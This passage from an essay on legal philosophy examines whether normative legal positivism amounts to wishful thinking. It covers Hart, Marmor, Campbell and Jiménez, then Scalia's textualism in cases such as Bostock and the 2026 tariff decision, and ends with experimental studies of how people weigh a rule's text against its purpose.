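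Hart also defended positivism on grounds of candour. In 1949 a West German court tried a woman for unlawfully depriving her husband of his liberty, and she pleaded that he had gone to prison under the statutes in force when he was imprisoned. As Hart told the story, the appeal court convicted her on the ground that the statute offended the conscience of all decent people and so had no legal force. Hart thought this hid a choice between two evils. The state could leave her unpunished, or it could punish her under a new retrospective law and admit that it was giving up the principle against retrospective punishment.

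H. O. Pappe showed in 1960 that Hart had relied on an inaccurate report. The court had accepted the statute as valid and convicted the woman for her own conduct, and Hart later asked readers to treat his version as hypothetical. Even as a hypothetical, the case gives his vocabulary only modest support. His vocabulary makes it harder for a court to avoid admitting that the woman had relied on what every official enforced as law, but a court that denied the statute was law could still admit this openly.

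### Would citizens criticise the state more?

In chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compared a wider concept of law, which covers every rule that passes a legal system's own tests of validity, with a narrower one that leaves out the morally iniquitous ones. He thought a "reasoned choice" between them should favour whichever does more for the study of law, clear moral deliberation, or both. Beyleveld and Brownsword (1985) start from this test in *The Practical Difference Between Natural-Law Theory and Legal Positivism*.

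Hart favoured the wider concept on both grounds. Scholars who dropped iniquitous rules from the study of law would have to study them under some other heading, even though courts make and apply them in the same way as other rules. The moral reason was that people facing an abuse of power need to remember that official certification of a rule doesn't settle whether to obey it. Hart thought they were more likely to remember this if they were used to thinking that laws can be iniquitous. Brian Bix has recently pointed out that Hart wanted people to keep law and morality apart when judging whole legal systems as well as single rules.

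The Scottish philosopher Neil MacCormick took up the argument in a pair of lectures, *A Moralistic Case for A-Moralistic Law?* (1985). Marmor counts the critical attitude that Hart hoped for among MacCormick's main reasons for positivism. *On the Preservation of Morality* (Stith, 1985), a commentary on MacCormick, warns that presenting a moral position as amoral may end up discrediting all public appeals to morality, including the ones the position itself rests on. This is a fair warning about the word "a-moralistic", because the positivist's critical citizen is supposed to say publicly that a statute is wicked, and she can't do that if her neighbours have learned to treat moral talk as out of place.

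Liam Murphy's *The Political Question of the Concept of Law* (2001) drew attention to how political Hart's reasons were. Unlike Dworkin, Hart declined to try to show law in its best light, partly on openly political grounds. Murphy at first had some sympathy with this. According to Campbell, he accepted that non-positivism encourages "quietism", or passive acceptance of what the state does, but only to a limited extent and for the population in general. In *Concepts of law* (2005), Murphy describes two ways this might happen. Citizens who associate law with moral value may assume that whatever officials direct has some moral authority. Or they may see injustice as the state's failure to be what it really is, which is a gentler criticism than saying that states often act unjustly.

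All these writers rely on the same empirical premise, that people who build merit into their idea of law become less critical of what the state presents as law. This is less obvious than it looks, because a consistent natural lawyer thinks a rule has to be good enough before it counts as law. Official approval should therefore prompt her to examine the rule, not to assume it is good. The premise holds only if people absorb half of her doctrine, remembering that law is good but forgetting that a given statute may therefore not be law. Many people may well be confused in this way, but that is a guess about psychology.

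The participants offer thin evidence. Campbell remarks that Hart and Lon Fuller, the American legal philosopher who answered him in 1958, disagreed mainly about facts and that neither used the evidence that might have settled them. Radbruch relied on his own experience of German lawyers, and Hart on the examples of Bentham and Austin, who were not typical citizens. Jiménez points to historical work by Oren Gross and Herlinde Pauer-Studer on Nazi jurists who endorsed non-positivist views of law. A law the regime passed in 1935 fits their account, since it allowed courts to punish acts that no statute covered if "healthy popular feeling" demanded it.

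That history weakens Radbruch's claim that positivism prepared the way, because a judge who consults healthy popular feeling is not following the slogan "law is law". It doesn't show that positivist citizens would have resisted more. Testing that would require comparing people who hold different concepts of law but have similar politics and face similar dangers. It would also require knowing whether their concept of law came before their attitude to the state, because someone who already distrusts the state may adopt positivism for that reason.

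Philip Soper, an American legal philosopher, argued in 1986 that which concept of law people hold makes no practical difference. He imagined one citizen, Gandhi, who tests every rule against morality, and another, Eichmann, who never does. Each behaves the same way whichever concept he holds. Jiménez replies that hardly anyone is like either of them. Most people give the law some weight without letting it replace their moral judgment, so what they count as law can affect what they do.

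This reply makes an effect possible again but doesn't settle which direction it would take. Suppose a citizen normally feels bound to obey the law. If she sees that a statute is vile and decides that it isn't law, she no longer feels bound to obey it, as Radbruch hoped. If she doesn't see that it is vile, Hart's advice might prompt her to consider whether it is. Which case is more common probably varies from country to country.

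### Why good effects don't make a theory true

Even solid evidence for Hart's prediction would not show that positivism is true. Marmor objects that even if it would be good for everybody to believe something, it doesn't follow that it is true. Most doctors would be glad if their patients believed that a treatment worked, but that belief would not make the treatment any better.

Marmor doesn't accuse Hart of this mistake. He distinguishes five positions that people run together when they call positivism a normative theory.

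| Position | Who holds it, as Marmor reads them | Marmor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Law ought to rest on social facts | Campbell | A political theory, which doesn't compete with a description of law |
| Law does rest on social facts, and it is good for people to recognise this | Hart and, for the most part, MacCormick | Compatible with a neutral description |
| Law does rest on social facts, and this is good too | Hart, in places | Ambiguous, but harmless in the sense Hart intended |
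| Law must rest on social facts to be legitimate, and therefore does | "Conventionalism", as Dworkin presents it | Invalid |
| Nobody can tell whether law rests on social facts without making moral claims | Dworkin, Waldron, Stephen Perry and others | Wrong about method |

Hart's position survives because he had separate reasons to think positivism was true. He believed that courts do identify and apply wicked rules as law, and added that people would be better off if they faced this. Marmor accepts that the Nazi period partly motivated Hart's theory, and says he shares Hart's moral views. But he thinks a theorist's motives have no bearing on whether the theory is correct, and are a subject for intellectual historians.

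The claim about method threatens this defence because, if nobody can describe law without making moral judgments, Hart had no morally neutral grounds to rely on. Perry, a legal philosopher, argues that any theory of law has to say what law is for, and that this requires moral argument. Waldron argues that disputes about what counts as law make no sense unless the people involved have some view about why it matters.

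Marmor grants that understanding law requires knowing what it does for people, just as understanding chess requires knowing that the players want to win. But he denies that understanding a purpose means approving of it. An anthropologist can report that a rite holds a community together without judging whether that is good, and a visitor can see that a baroque church was built to glorify Catholicism without admiring the church or Catholicism.

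This answers Perry well as long as theorists agree about what they are describing. Jiménez doubts that they do. He thinks the main theories of law fit people's shared intuitions about particular cases roughly equally well and that the debate over law's nature has reached a stalemate. If he is right, a philosopher who wants to stay neutral can suspend judgment, but a judge cannot, because she has to decide cases.

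### Campbell's rereading of Hart

Hart insisted that *The Concept of Law* was descriptive. In the Postscript, which his editors published in 1994 after his death, he said that his account was morally neutral and did not try to justify anything. Campbell reads the book for its public meaning, as he wants judges to read a statute, and thinks it does not fit Hart's description of it.

Campbell's best evidence is a passage that Waldron also read as an evaluation, in which Hart says that rules for identifying, changing and enforcing other rules remedy the "defects" of a simpler society. Hart calls the gains "immense", though he warns that the new central power may oppress people whose support it doesn't need. Campbell reads this as a recommendation. He also notes that Hart says each legal system has one shared rule for identifying its laws, without having done the research that such a factual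 claim would need. Campbell suspects that Hart believed it because a legal system works better when its judges agree.

In 1970 Campbell had named this kind of mistake the *normative fallacy*, which means letting beliefs about what ought to be the case influence claims about what is the case. Campbell, who openly recommends positivism, therefore suspects Hart of wishful thinking. He would rather Hart had stopped claiming neutrality and argued that legal systems ought to keep moral tests out of the criteria for valid law. In the Postscript, Hart instead accepted that a legal system may include such tests and expressed no regret about it.

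Campbell is convincing about the tone of the book. Hart obviously thought that courts and legislatures were worth having. But in the passages Campbell relies on, Hart mostly praises societies with official ways of identifying, changing and enforcing their rules. He doesn't recommend changing the meaning of the word "law" there. He does recommend it in chapter 9, but Marmor can reply that Hart offered that argument as an additional reason for accepting something he already took to be true. So Campbell has found more moral advice in Hart than Hart admitted to, but hasn't shown that Hart's description of law depends on it.

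### Can people change what law is?

Unlike tables and mountains, law exists only because people treat some things as law. Schauer (2021), in *Normative Legal Positivism*, argues that because law is an artefact, a culture can modify its concept of law to make it as useful as possible. He separates two kinds of normative positivism, one addressed to the people who design legal institutions and one to those who work in them. He adds that choosing to treat legal theory as a normative enterprise is itself a normative position.

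If Schauer is right, the charge of wishful thinking is weaker. Someone who says that banknotes would be more convenient than gold is proposing a change in what people use as money, not mistaking what money is now. If enough people come to accept banknotes, banknotes will be money.

In *Better to See Law This Way*, Murphy (2008) finds Hart's ethical case for positivism and Fuller's case against it equally compelling. Such arguments explain why philosophers care so much about the dispute, but Murphy had come to think they have no chance of changing the social world enough to make either view true. According to Jiménez, Murphy reasons that the concept of law belongs to ordinary speech, and that millions of speakers can't realistically be expected to converge on one usage because a philosopher has shown that it would be beneficial. Murphy also thought that working out which concept would be best,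 all things considered, is too complex for anyone.

Schauer and Murphy could both be right, since a culture may be able to change its concept of law, but not by reading legal philosophy. Jiménez agrees with Murphy at least this far. He says merely changing how people think about law doesn't change what law is, although a lasting change in collective practice might eventually do so.

### A working concept for officials

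Jiménez therefore gives up trying to make positivism true. He distinguishes a *foundational concept* of law, which captures what law really is, from an *operative concept*, which governs how people in a particular field think, speak and draw conclusions. He argues that judges and lawyers in liberal democracies should adopt a positivist operative concept, whatever the correct foundational concept turns out to be.

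Jiménez says that a judge may believe that law is ultimately a branch of morality and still decide, for moral reasons, to identify it in court by its sources. People who handle guns follow a similar policy when they treat every gun as loaded. The policy is a good one, but its benefits don't make every gun loaded. People can follow it without believing that every gun is loaded, and instructors can explain this openly to their pupils. Jiménez considers the worry that such a judge would be deceiving the public. He answers that her policy requires restraint, not deceit, and that she can say publicly that she is exercising it.

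Jiménez answers Murphy by pointing out that lawyers are a much smaller group than speakers of a language and share a common training. He cites work in comparative law which suggests that legal professions already differ in their ideas of law. American lawyers find Dworkin's account close to common sense, while German lawyers find it bizarre and prefer Kelsen's. This is some evidence that a profession's idea of law can vary, but not that American and German courts reach different results because of it, since their codes, procedures and methods of appointing judges also differ.

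Jiménez gives an example in which an operative concept of law would change the result of a case. A statute excludes same-sex couples from marriage, and nothing in the constitution, read by the accepted methods, lets a judge set it aside. Two judges think the statute is unjust. One is a positivist and rules that a same-sex couple can't marry. The other looks for the moral principles that best justify the legal system as a whole, and may find that the couple can. Jiménez admits that the second ruling is attractive, but he objects that it makes the law look better than it is, whereas the positivist's ruling shows the victims exactly which provision the legislature has to repeal.

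The couple might reasonably prefer to be allowed to marry. Jiménez's stronger argument is that letting judges read their moral convictions into a statute is risky, because those convictions may be bad ones, and the next judge may use the same freedom to take away a marriage that the legislature has allowed. He concedes that non-positivism would do better if four conditions all held: judges reason about morality at least as well as ordinary citizens, people can agree on what counts as reasoning well, the other branches of government respond less than judges do to the public's moral views, and the judges largely agree with one another. He thinks this combination is extremely rare. In apartheid South Africa, parliament didn't respond to most of the population, but the judges also came from the white minority, so it is doubtful that the first condition held.

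The example also works only if the judges believe their job is to apply the law. A judge who classifies the statute as law could still refuse to enforce it, as Hart would have wanted someone to do in Germany. Jiménez accepts this but replies that most judges in contemporary democracies think they should generally apply the law, so changing what they count as law will usually change what they decide.

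In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Matthieu Queloz argues that people should judge a concept by whether it meets the needs they have in their circumstances. By that test, one concept of law may not suit everybody. A historian explaining how German courts worked in 1944 needs a concept that includes the statutes they enforced, but a judge in 1949 who had to decide what to do to people who had used those statutes may have needed a different one. Hillary Nye goes further and proposes that legal philosophers stop talking about the nature of law and use several concepts for their different questions.

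Jiménez considers a proposal like Nye's. He accepts that he could drop the word "concept" from his advice and say instead that judges and lawyers should decide and argue cases on the basis of norms from authoritative sources, and that only social facts should determine which sources have authority. He finds this wording clumsy and prefers to keep the concept as a useful tool. But worded this way, his advice is a duty of office, close to the ones Campbell assigns to judges.

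Stated in that form, normative positivism is not wishful thinking, because it is a claim about what officials should do, and good consequences are the right kind of reason for such a claim. Hart's advice to citizens also avoids the charge if he has independent reasons for thinking positivism true, but it rests on a prediction that nobody in the debate has tested. The charge does apply to the argument that law must already rest on social facts because it would be better if it did. The duty of office would still be bad advice if judges who followed it did more harm than judges who didn't, and it would be impossible to follow if people can't apply rules without consulting their moral views.

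## Does textualism put normative positivism into practice?

Many American judges already claim to follow a duty of this kind. They practise *textualism*, a method in which the judge applies the public meaning of an enacted text and sets aside its drafters' purposes and her own view of the best outcome. It closely resembles the contextual textualism that Campbell recommended in Australia. Its best-known advocate was Antonin Scalia, who sat on the United States Supreme Court from 1986 until his death in 2016.

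### From the words to the ruling

Scalia explained the method through an 1892 case that he thought the Court had got badly wrong. A New York church had hired an English clergyman as its rector. A federal statute made it illegal to help bring a foreigner into the country under an existing contract "to perform labor or service of any kind", and the government sought to fine the church. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, the Court admitted that the contract fell within the letter of the statute but said it was outside the statute's spirit and its makers' intention. The Court spent seven pages on America's character as a religious nation and ruled for the church. Scalia (1995) called this "nothing but judicial law-making" in *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*, lectures that he later published in *A Matter of Interpretation*.

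A textualist judge would start by identifying the text, which is the words that both houses of Congress passed and the President signed. Speeches and committee reports aren't part of it. Scalia says that if both houses have passed a ban on selling some technology abroad, a sale is still lawful until the President signs, even if everyone knows that he wants the ban.

Next, she asks what a reasonable person, reading the words alongside the rest of the law, would have taken them to mean when Congress enacted them. Scalia calls this meaning "objectified" intent, to distinguish it from what the legislators privately had in mind. On this reading, a rector performs a service because he works for his church for pay.

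She can check that reading with *canons*, which are conventional rules for interpreting legal texts. Under one canon, a word in a list takes some of its meaning from its neighbours. Under another, a list of exceptions suggests that the general rule covers everything not on the list. The statute in *Holy Trinity* exempted actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants. If "labor or service" had meant only manual work, Congress would have had no reason to exempt singers.

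She doesn't go on to ask whether it is sensible to fine a church for hiring a clergyman, because "Congress can enact foolish statutes as well as wise ones". Scalia would correct an obvious slip of the pen, such as "defendant" where only "plaintiff" makes sense, but not a law that merely goes too far.

Textualists don't always take words literally. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had offered an unloaded gun in exchange for cocaine, on the ground that he had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. Scalia dissented, saying that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" isn't asking whether your grandfather's antique cane hangs in the hallway. Deciding what people ordinarily mean by "use" takes judgment, though not moral judgment, and six of his colleagues disagreed with him.

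### Three grounds for stopping at the text

Scalia's lectures rest mainly on democracy. He argues that people are bound by the laws a legislature enacts, not by its unexpressed wishes. He also expects a judge who searches for those wishes to ask what a wise person would have meant, and so to conclude that the law means what she thinks it ought to mean. His case doesn't assume that judges reason badly about morality. Schauer (1988) gives a similar reason in *Formalism*, where he finds it plausible that the public should make the moral decisions involved in governing the United States even if the University of Michigan's philosophy department would make better ones.

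Democracy is a reason to follow whatever the legislature enacted, including a vague standard. Scalia (1989) gave his reasons for wanting clear rules in an earlier essay, *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, about the law judges make when they decide how broadly to state the ground of a decision. A court can announce a general rule, or it can say that "on balance" nine factors favour the plaintiff and leave later cases open. Scalia prefers the general rule, partly because people can find out in advance what it requires. He also thinks people need to see courts treating them equally, and he compares them to children, who will accept having no television at all but won't accept a brother being allowed to watch when they can't.

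Scalia's other reasons concern the judge's weaknesses. If she announces a general rule, she has to apply it in the next case even when she dislikes the result. A firm rule also makes it easier for her to free a defendant whom the public hates when she must. Campbell would rather have judges decide as little as possible and let parliament make the rules. Scalia once agreed that narrow rulings were the modest course, but came to think that they leave a judge free to do as she likes in the next case.

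Schauer's article is the most careful defence of *formalism*, which means deciding by a rule's terms even where its purpose or the merits favour a different result. For example, in July 1986 a Vermont state senator named Hunter brought his nominating petition to the county clerk's office at 5:03 p.m., three minutes after the deadline. The clerk said she wouldn't break the law "for Jesus Christ himself" and refused the petition.

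Perhaps the three-minute delay did no harm, but Schauer argues that if the clerk may waive the deadline whenever it serves no purpose, it becomes a rule of thumb. The next candidate, who arrives at 5:20, then has to guess what the clerk thinks the deadline is for.

Schauer acknowledges that rules "doom decisionmaking to mediocrity", because an official who follows them can never do better than one who finds the best answer in every case, and will sometimes do worse. It makes sense to accept this only where officials are likely to be mistaken, incompetent or wicked, or where somebody else ought to be deciding. He therefore doesn't claim that courts in general should be formalist. He suggests a compromise, *presumptive formalism*, under which an official follows the rule unless the result would be preposterous. A ban on vehicles in the park would keep out a quiet electric golf cart, but not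 a truck that veterans had put up as a memorial. Someone has to decide what is preposterous, and Schauer admits that the presumption might in practice be either absolute or worthless.

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, rested his case for sticking to the text almost entirely on judges' limited competence. In *Judging under Uncertainty* (2006) he complained that theorists compare methods of interpretation as if ideal judges would use them, when real judges are busy generalists. Nobody knows whether studying a statute's drafting history improves judges' decisions on average, but it certainly takes time and money. He concluded that judges should follow clear and specific texts, and otherwise defer to government agencies on statutes and to legislatures on the Constitution.

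Vermeule had earlier examined the legislative history of *Holy Trinity*. The Court had relied partly on a Senate committee report, which said that the committee would have preferred to limit the ban to manual labour but had left the wording alone so that the bill could pass before the session ended. Vermeule pointed out that the bill did not pass in that session. The Senate took it up again in the next one, when it had time to narrow the wording but didn't. The legal scholar Carol Chomsky later studied the same history and concluded that the Court had been right. Their disagreement is some evidence for Vermeule's position, since two specialists with plenty of time couldn't agree on what a judge should have found.

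Vermeule's argument would work just as well for judges who served a king. But it depends on facts that could change, and it requires judges to trust agencies. In 2024, the Supreme Court's textualists instead ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

### *Bostock* and the meaning of "because of"

Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned being gay, and a funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, whom it had hired as a man, after she said she planned to live and work as a woman. All three cases were brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids an employer to dismiss anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), six Supreme Court justices held that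 the statute protected these employees. Three dissented, and both sides claimed to be textualists.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted for the sake of argument that in 1964 "sex" meant the biological distinction between male and female. He read "because of" as a *but-for* test, under which one thing is a cause of another if the other would not have happened without it. An event can have several such causes. If two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each mistake is a but-for cause.

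To apply the test, one changes a single fact and sees whether the outcome changes. Gorsuch imagined a man and a woman who work for the same employer, are both attracted to men, and are otherwise alike in every relevant way. If the employer fires the man for being attracted to men but keeps the woman, the man would have kept his job had he been a woman. His sex is therefore a but-for cause of his dismissal, even if the employer would give his homosexuality as the reason. Nobody in Congress seems to have expected this result in 1964, but Gorsuch held that the legislators' expectations could not limit the words they had enacted. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School, Scalia had reasoned in much the same way in 1998, when he read the statute to cover men who sexually harass other men at work.

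Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the two employees in the comparison differ in sexual orientation as well as sex, as OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County* explains. An employer who fires gay people would fire both a gay man and a lesbian, so changing the employee's sex while keeping orientation fixed makes no difference. Alito added that an employer could refuse gay applicants without knowing whether they were men or women. Gorsuch replied that an employer would still break the law by asking applicants to tick a box if they were either black or Catholic and rejecting everyone who ticked it, even without learning which they were.

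Gorsuch's reply deals with the employer who doesn't know the applicant's sex, but it doesn't establish what to hold constant. Gorsuch holds constant attraction to men, and Alito holds constant attraction to one's own sex. The words "because of" don't settle which is right. Gorsuch's best argument is that nobody can define "attraction to one's own sex" without mentioning sex, and the statute makes sex irrelevant to dismissal.

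Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued instead that the majority had mistaken literal meaning for ordinary meaning. An "American flag" could literally be any flag made in America, but people use the phrase for the Stars and Stripes. Most people, he said, would say that Bostock's employer fired him for being gay, not for being a man. He added that in the first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether Title VII covered sexual orientation, all 30 judges had said it did not.

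Grove (2020), in *Which Textualism?*, uses the case to distinguish two versions of the method. *Formalistic* textualists concentrate on the words and their immediate linguistic context, while *flexible* textualists also consider the social context and a reading's practical consequences. The majority opinion was formalistic and the dissents were more flexible. Alito, for example, listed consequences for bathrooms, women's sports and religious employers. Grove prefers the formalistic version because she thinks it better protects the courts' legitimacy.

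Formalistic textualism seems to suit normative positivism better because it gives a judge fewer places to bring in her own values, whereas a flexible textualist has to choose which consequences matter. But in *Bostock* the formalistic reading did badly on predictability. An employer's lawyer who relied on Gorsuch's logic in 1990 would have been wrong about every appeals court that had ruled on the question. The flexible reading matched what most people had understood the statute to mean for decades, which is what people need to know to plan around it. Experiments could partly settle how ordinary readers understand such words, and the results may not favour either side.

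### Two words and a trade war

In 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. The act lets a President who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. No previous President had used it to impose tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act doesn't authorize tariffs.

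Chief Justice John Roberts worked through the textualist steps in his opinion. A 1979 law dictionary defined "regulate" in terms such as controlling and directing by rule, and didn't mention taxing. Roberts noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading, but even the government agreed that the commission can't tax it. "Regulate" is also one of nine verbs in the provision, and none of the others, such as "investigate" and "block", concerns raising revenue. The same verbs also apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

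Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito, the same three justices who dissented in *Bostock*. He wrote that "statutory text, history, and precedent" show the answer is "clearly yes", because tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports (quoted in Education Week, 2026). The dissent's sharpest point, reported in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* (2026), is that everyone agreed the President could use the act to ban all imports from a country, so it seems odd that he can't take the milder step of charging a duty on them. The majority answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue.

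The six justices in the majority gave different reasons for the result. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic and political importance. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. According to Dorsey's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* (2026), Gorsuch and Barrett each wrote separately about the doctrine. In earlier cases Gorsuch had defended it as a way to protect the constitutional separation of powers, while Barrett had treated it as common sense about context. Barrett said that a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun hasn't authorized a two-day trip to an amusement park.

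The justices could apply these arguments without deciding whether the tariffs were good policy, and Roberts and Kavanaugh both said that this wasn't the question. But "major" is a matter of degree, and the doctrine doesn't specify how important a power must be or how clear Congress has to be. Scalia said that presumptions like this trouble an honest textualist because they add a thumb of uncertain weight to the scales. Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now", but she took it back in a 2022 dissent, writing that doctrines like this appear as "get-out-of-text-free cards" when the method would frustrate the Court's broader goals.

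### How far the match goes

Textualists and normative positivists want some of the same things from judges. *Faces of Formalism*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, finds that formalists agree on little beyond the principle that interpretation should constrain judgments about what the law ought to be. That principle fits Campbell's view. But textualists only tell American judges how to read what a legislature has already enacted, and faithful reading would not have made Montana's old speed rule any clearer. Normative positivists also advise the people who write laws and constitutions.

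A source-based test also doesn't favour textualism over its main rival, which looks for the drafters' intentions. Committee reports and senators' statements in debate are social facts too. A judge who sincerely uses them to find those intentions isn't asking what would be best, so a normative positivist can't object that she is consulting morality. The normative positivist has to argue instead that citizens can't easily find these materials, that nobody voted for them, and that judges will see in them what they want to see.

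The Constitution is a harder problem because it contains words such as "cruel" and "unreasonable". In *The rule of law as a law of law*, Calabresi argues that Scalia's preference for rules fits the original Constitution much less well than people recognise, because it prescribes standards in many places, including its grants of power. If so, a judge who follows the text sometimes has to give up the clear rules Scalia praised.

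Scalia replied that the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" enacted the judgments about cruelty that Americans held in 1791. A judge can then ask what people thought at the time, which is a historical question. Dworkin answered that people who forbid cruelty normally mean to forbid what is really cruel, not just what they think is cruel. If that is what readers in 1791 understood, textualism itself requires judges to make moral judgments. Scalia's reading suits a normative positivist better, but a textualist isn't entitled to choose it for that reason and needs evidence that it is what the words meant.

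Textualists can reply to the charge that their method settles too little by saying that the Supreme Court mostly takes cases on which lower courts disagree, so its split decisions are a poor guide to how often a text gives a clear answer. They can also say that getting judges to argue about words at all is progress. In *Of Lions and Bears*, a 2016 lecture in praise of Scalia, Gorsuch recalls Kagan's account of their time at law school, when people approached a statute by asking what it should be. Both points are fair, but *Progressive Textualism* reports that neither prominent cases nor empirical studies support the hope that a shared commitment to the text will produce uniform results.

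Their other evidence is that textualist judges sometimes vote against their own politics. Scalia, who disliked flag burners, voted to strike down a ban on burning the flag. Gorsuch and Barrett, whom Trump had appointed, voted against his tariffs. Such votes suggest that something other than party loyalty influenced the judges, but not necessarily the text. In The New Republic, the judge Richard Posner objected that flag burning was a curious example for Scalia to give, because the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" and does not mention protest without words.

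### Vermeule changes his mind

Vermeule later gave up on the approach. In a 2020 essay he wrote that *originalism*, the counterpart of textualism for the Constitution, had been useful to conservatives while they were a minority among lawyers but had outlived its usefulness. In *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022) he argued that officials should read legal texts in light of an older tradition, running through Roman law and Aquinas, in which law is reason directed to the common good. He still wanted judges to respect what legislatures and agencies decide within reasonable limits. But he no longer thought judges could identify the law without moral principles, because a text often has several possible meanings at different levels of generality, and a judge can't tell from the words which level to choose.

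Gorsuch and Alito had a choice of that sort when they decided what to hold constant in *Bostock*. Vermeule is right that the statute's words didn't settle that choice. But that doesn't mean judges should make it by asking what serves the common good, which Americans disagree about at least as much as the meaning of "because of". Vermeule's earlier reason for caution also still applies, despite his new book. If judges can't reliably tell what a committee meant in the 1880s, it is hard to see why they would do better with the purposes of law as a whole.

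## Can people apply rules without moral judgment?

Campbell and Scalia both tell judges to set their moral views aside, but this advice is useful only if judges can follow it well enough. If a judge's sympathy for a defendant affects her decision more than the law does, telling her to follow the law gives the public little predictability or control. Researchers have tested this ability mostly with invented cases in which the wording of a rule conflicts with sympathy or good sense.

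In real cases, it is rarely clear what moved the judge. Irish law requires an applicant for citizenship to have had a year's "continuous residence", and in 2019 the High Court held that even a day trip abroad would break it. The Court of Appeal called this "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, point out that the appeal judges didn't explain exactly what led them away from the text. The judges may have been following parliament's purpose, which is a social fact, or their own sense of what it is reasonable to ask of an immigrant. Normative positivists object much more to judges relying on their own sense of what is reasonable.

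### Text, purpose and blame

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers, most without legal training, about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking and annoyed his customers. The volunteers then decided whether various visitors had broken the rule. Nearly all (96 per cent) said that a badly behaved dog broke it, 90 per cent said the same of a dog so quiet that it could pass for a toy, and 23 per cent said the same of a cat. They rated a guide dog as clearly a dog, but 48 per cent said that it broke the rule. Guide dogs are a slightly awkward example, because many countries require restaurants to admit them and some volunteers may have read that exception into the rule.

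Overall, the rule's wording mattered more than its purpose. Each extra point on a seven-point rating of whether the animal was a dog went with 57 per cent higher odds of finding a violation, compared with 30 per cent for each extra point on whether it bothered the customers.

Flanagan and colleagues ran six experiments with 2,473 people to find out whether people depart from a rule's words out of respect for its purpose or because of their own moral views. In the first, 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland read about rules with either a good or an evil purpose. For example, a nuclear plant admits only "trained personnel" to its control room, and someone enters who obeys the rule's words but defeats its purpose. In one version, the managers want to prevent accidents, and the visitor has done the training but forgotten it. In the other, the managers want to hide cruel radiation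 experiments, and the visitor is a human rights activist who has done the training.

The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Defeating a good purpose raised their ratings by about 2 points, but defeating an evil one raised them by only a third of a point, which could easily be chance. Violating the rule's wording raised them by 2.3 to 2.9 points, whether the purpose was good or evil. So the students gave the most weight to the text, and gave weight to the rule-maker's purpose only when it was good.

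In the second experiment, 168 students judged cases that included a blind customer who brings a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant where dogs are banned. Some read that the owner looked after the dog, and others that he had forced it into an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four such cases, in which someone broke the words of a rule but not its purpose, making the person blameworthy raised the average rating from 2.6 to 4.4, even though the bad behavior had no bearing on whether the words applied. When the person followed the words but defeated the purpose, for instance by bringing in a badly behaved monkey, bad character made no clear difference. People seem more willing to excuse a decent person who breaks the words of a rule than to convict an unpleasant person who follows them.

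The students may have said "no violation" when they meant "no punishment", so the third experiment had 213 online participants rate the morality of the conduct separately from its legality. They also read that the country's constitution placed no limits on the legislature and didn't mention individual rights. Blame still raised the violation ratings when someone had broken only the words of the rule, but by 0.7 points instead of 1.8. The comparison is loose because the participants and questions were different, but it suggests that disapproval affects people's legal verdicts less when they can express it separately.

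Flanagan and colleagues conclude that personal disapproval explains these effects. Their evidence includes a correlation of 0.60 in the first experiment between finding a violation and saying that the person had done "a bad thing". But the students gave their moral ratings after their verdicts, so the verdicts may have had some influence on the ratings. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* that people judge the same act to be more wrong when they learn that it was illegal. Flanagan and colleagues' experiments still show that changing the purpose or the person's character changes the verdict, even if disapproval isn't the whole reason.

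### Time to think

The fourth experiment used short cases, such as one about a guest who wears shoes in a house whose owner has banned them to keep the floors clean. Some of the 359 participants had four seconds to say whether the person had broken the rule. The others had to wait 15 seconds, could reread the case and had to explain their answer briefly.

| What the person did | Found a violation within 4 seconds | Found a violation after the delay |
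|---|---|---|
| Broke the words and defeated the purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Broke only the words | 52% | 67% |
| Defeated only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

The delay moved verdicts towards the text by 15 to 17 percentage points where text and purpose conflicted, and made almost no difference elsewhere. We cannot tell how much of this came from the extra time and how much from rereading the rule or writing an explanation. That uncertainty matters less for judges, who usually do all three, than for a patrol officer at the roadside, who may do none of them.

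Struchiner and colleagues found that encouraging people to think analytically removed the effect of blame. Flanagan and colleagues found only a reduction in that effect, and a third of their participants still excused someone who had broken a rule's wording but not its purpose.

The last two experiments varied how easily people could guess a rule's purpose from its words. For example, a headmaster who bans phones in the classroom probably wants pupils to pay attention, but he might instead want to stop them envying one another's gadgets. When the purpose was obscure, the 404 participants in the fifth experiment treated breaking the words as the clearer violation. When it was obvious, they treated defeating the purpose as slightly worse. Whether the rule-breaker knew the purpose made no difference. A repeat with 1,204 people gave similar results under time pressure, but after a delay, participants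 treated breaking the words as the clearer violation even when the purpose was obvious. The results are a slight problem for Bentham, who wanted every law to make its purpose plain, because people apparently enforce such laws less literally.

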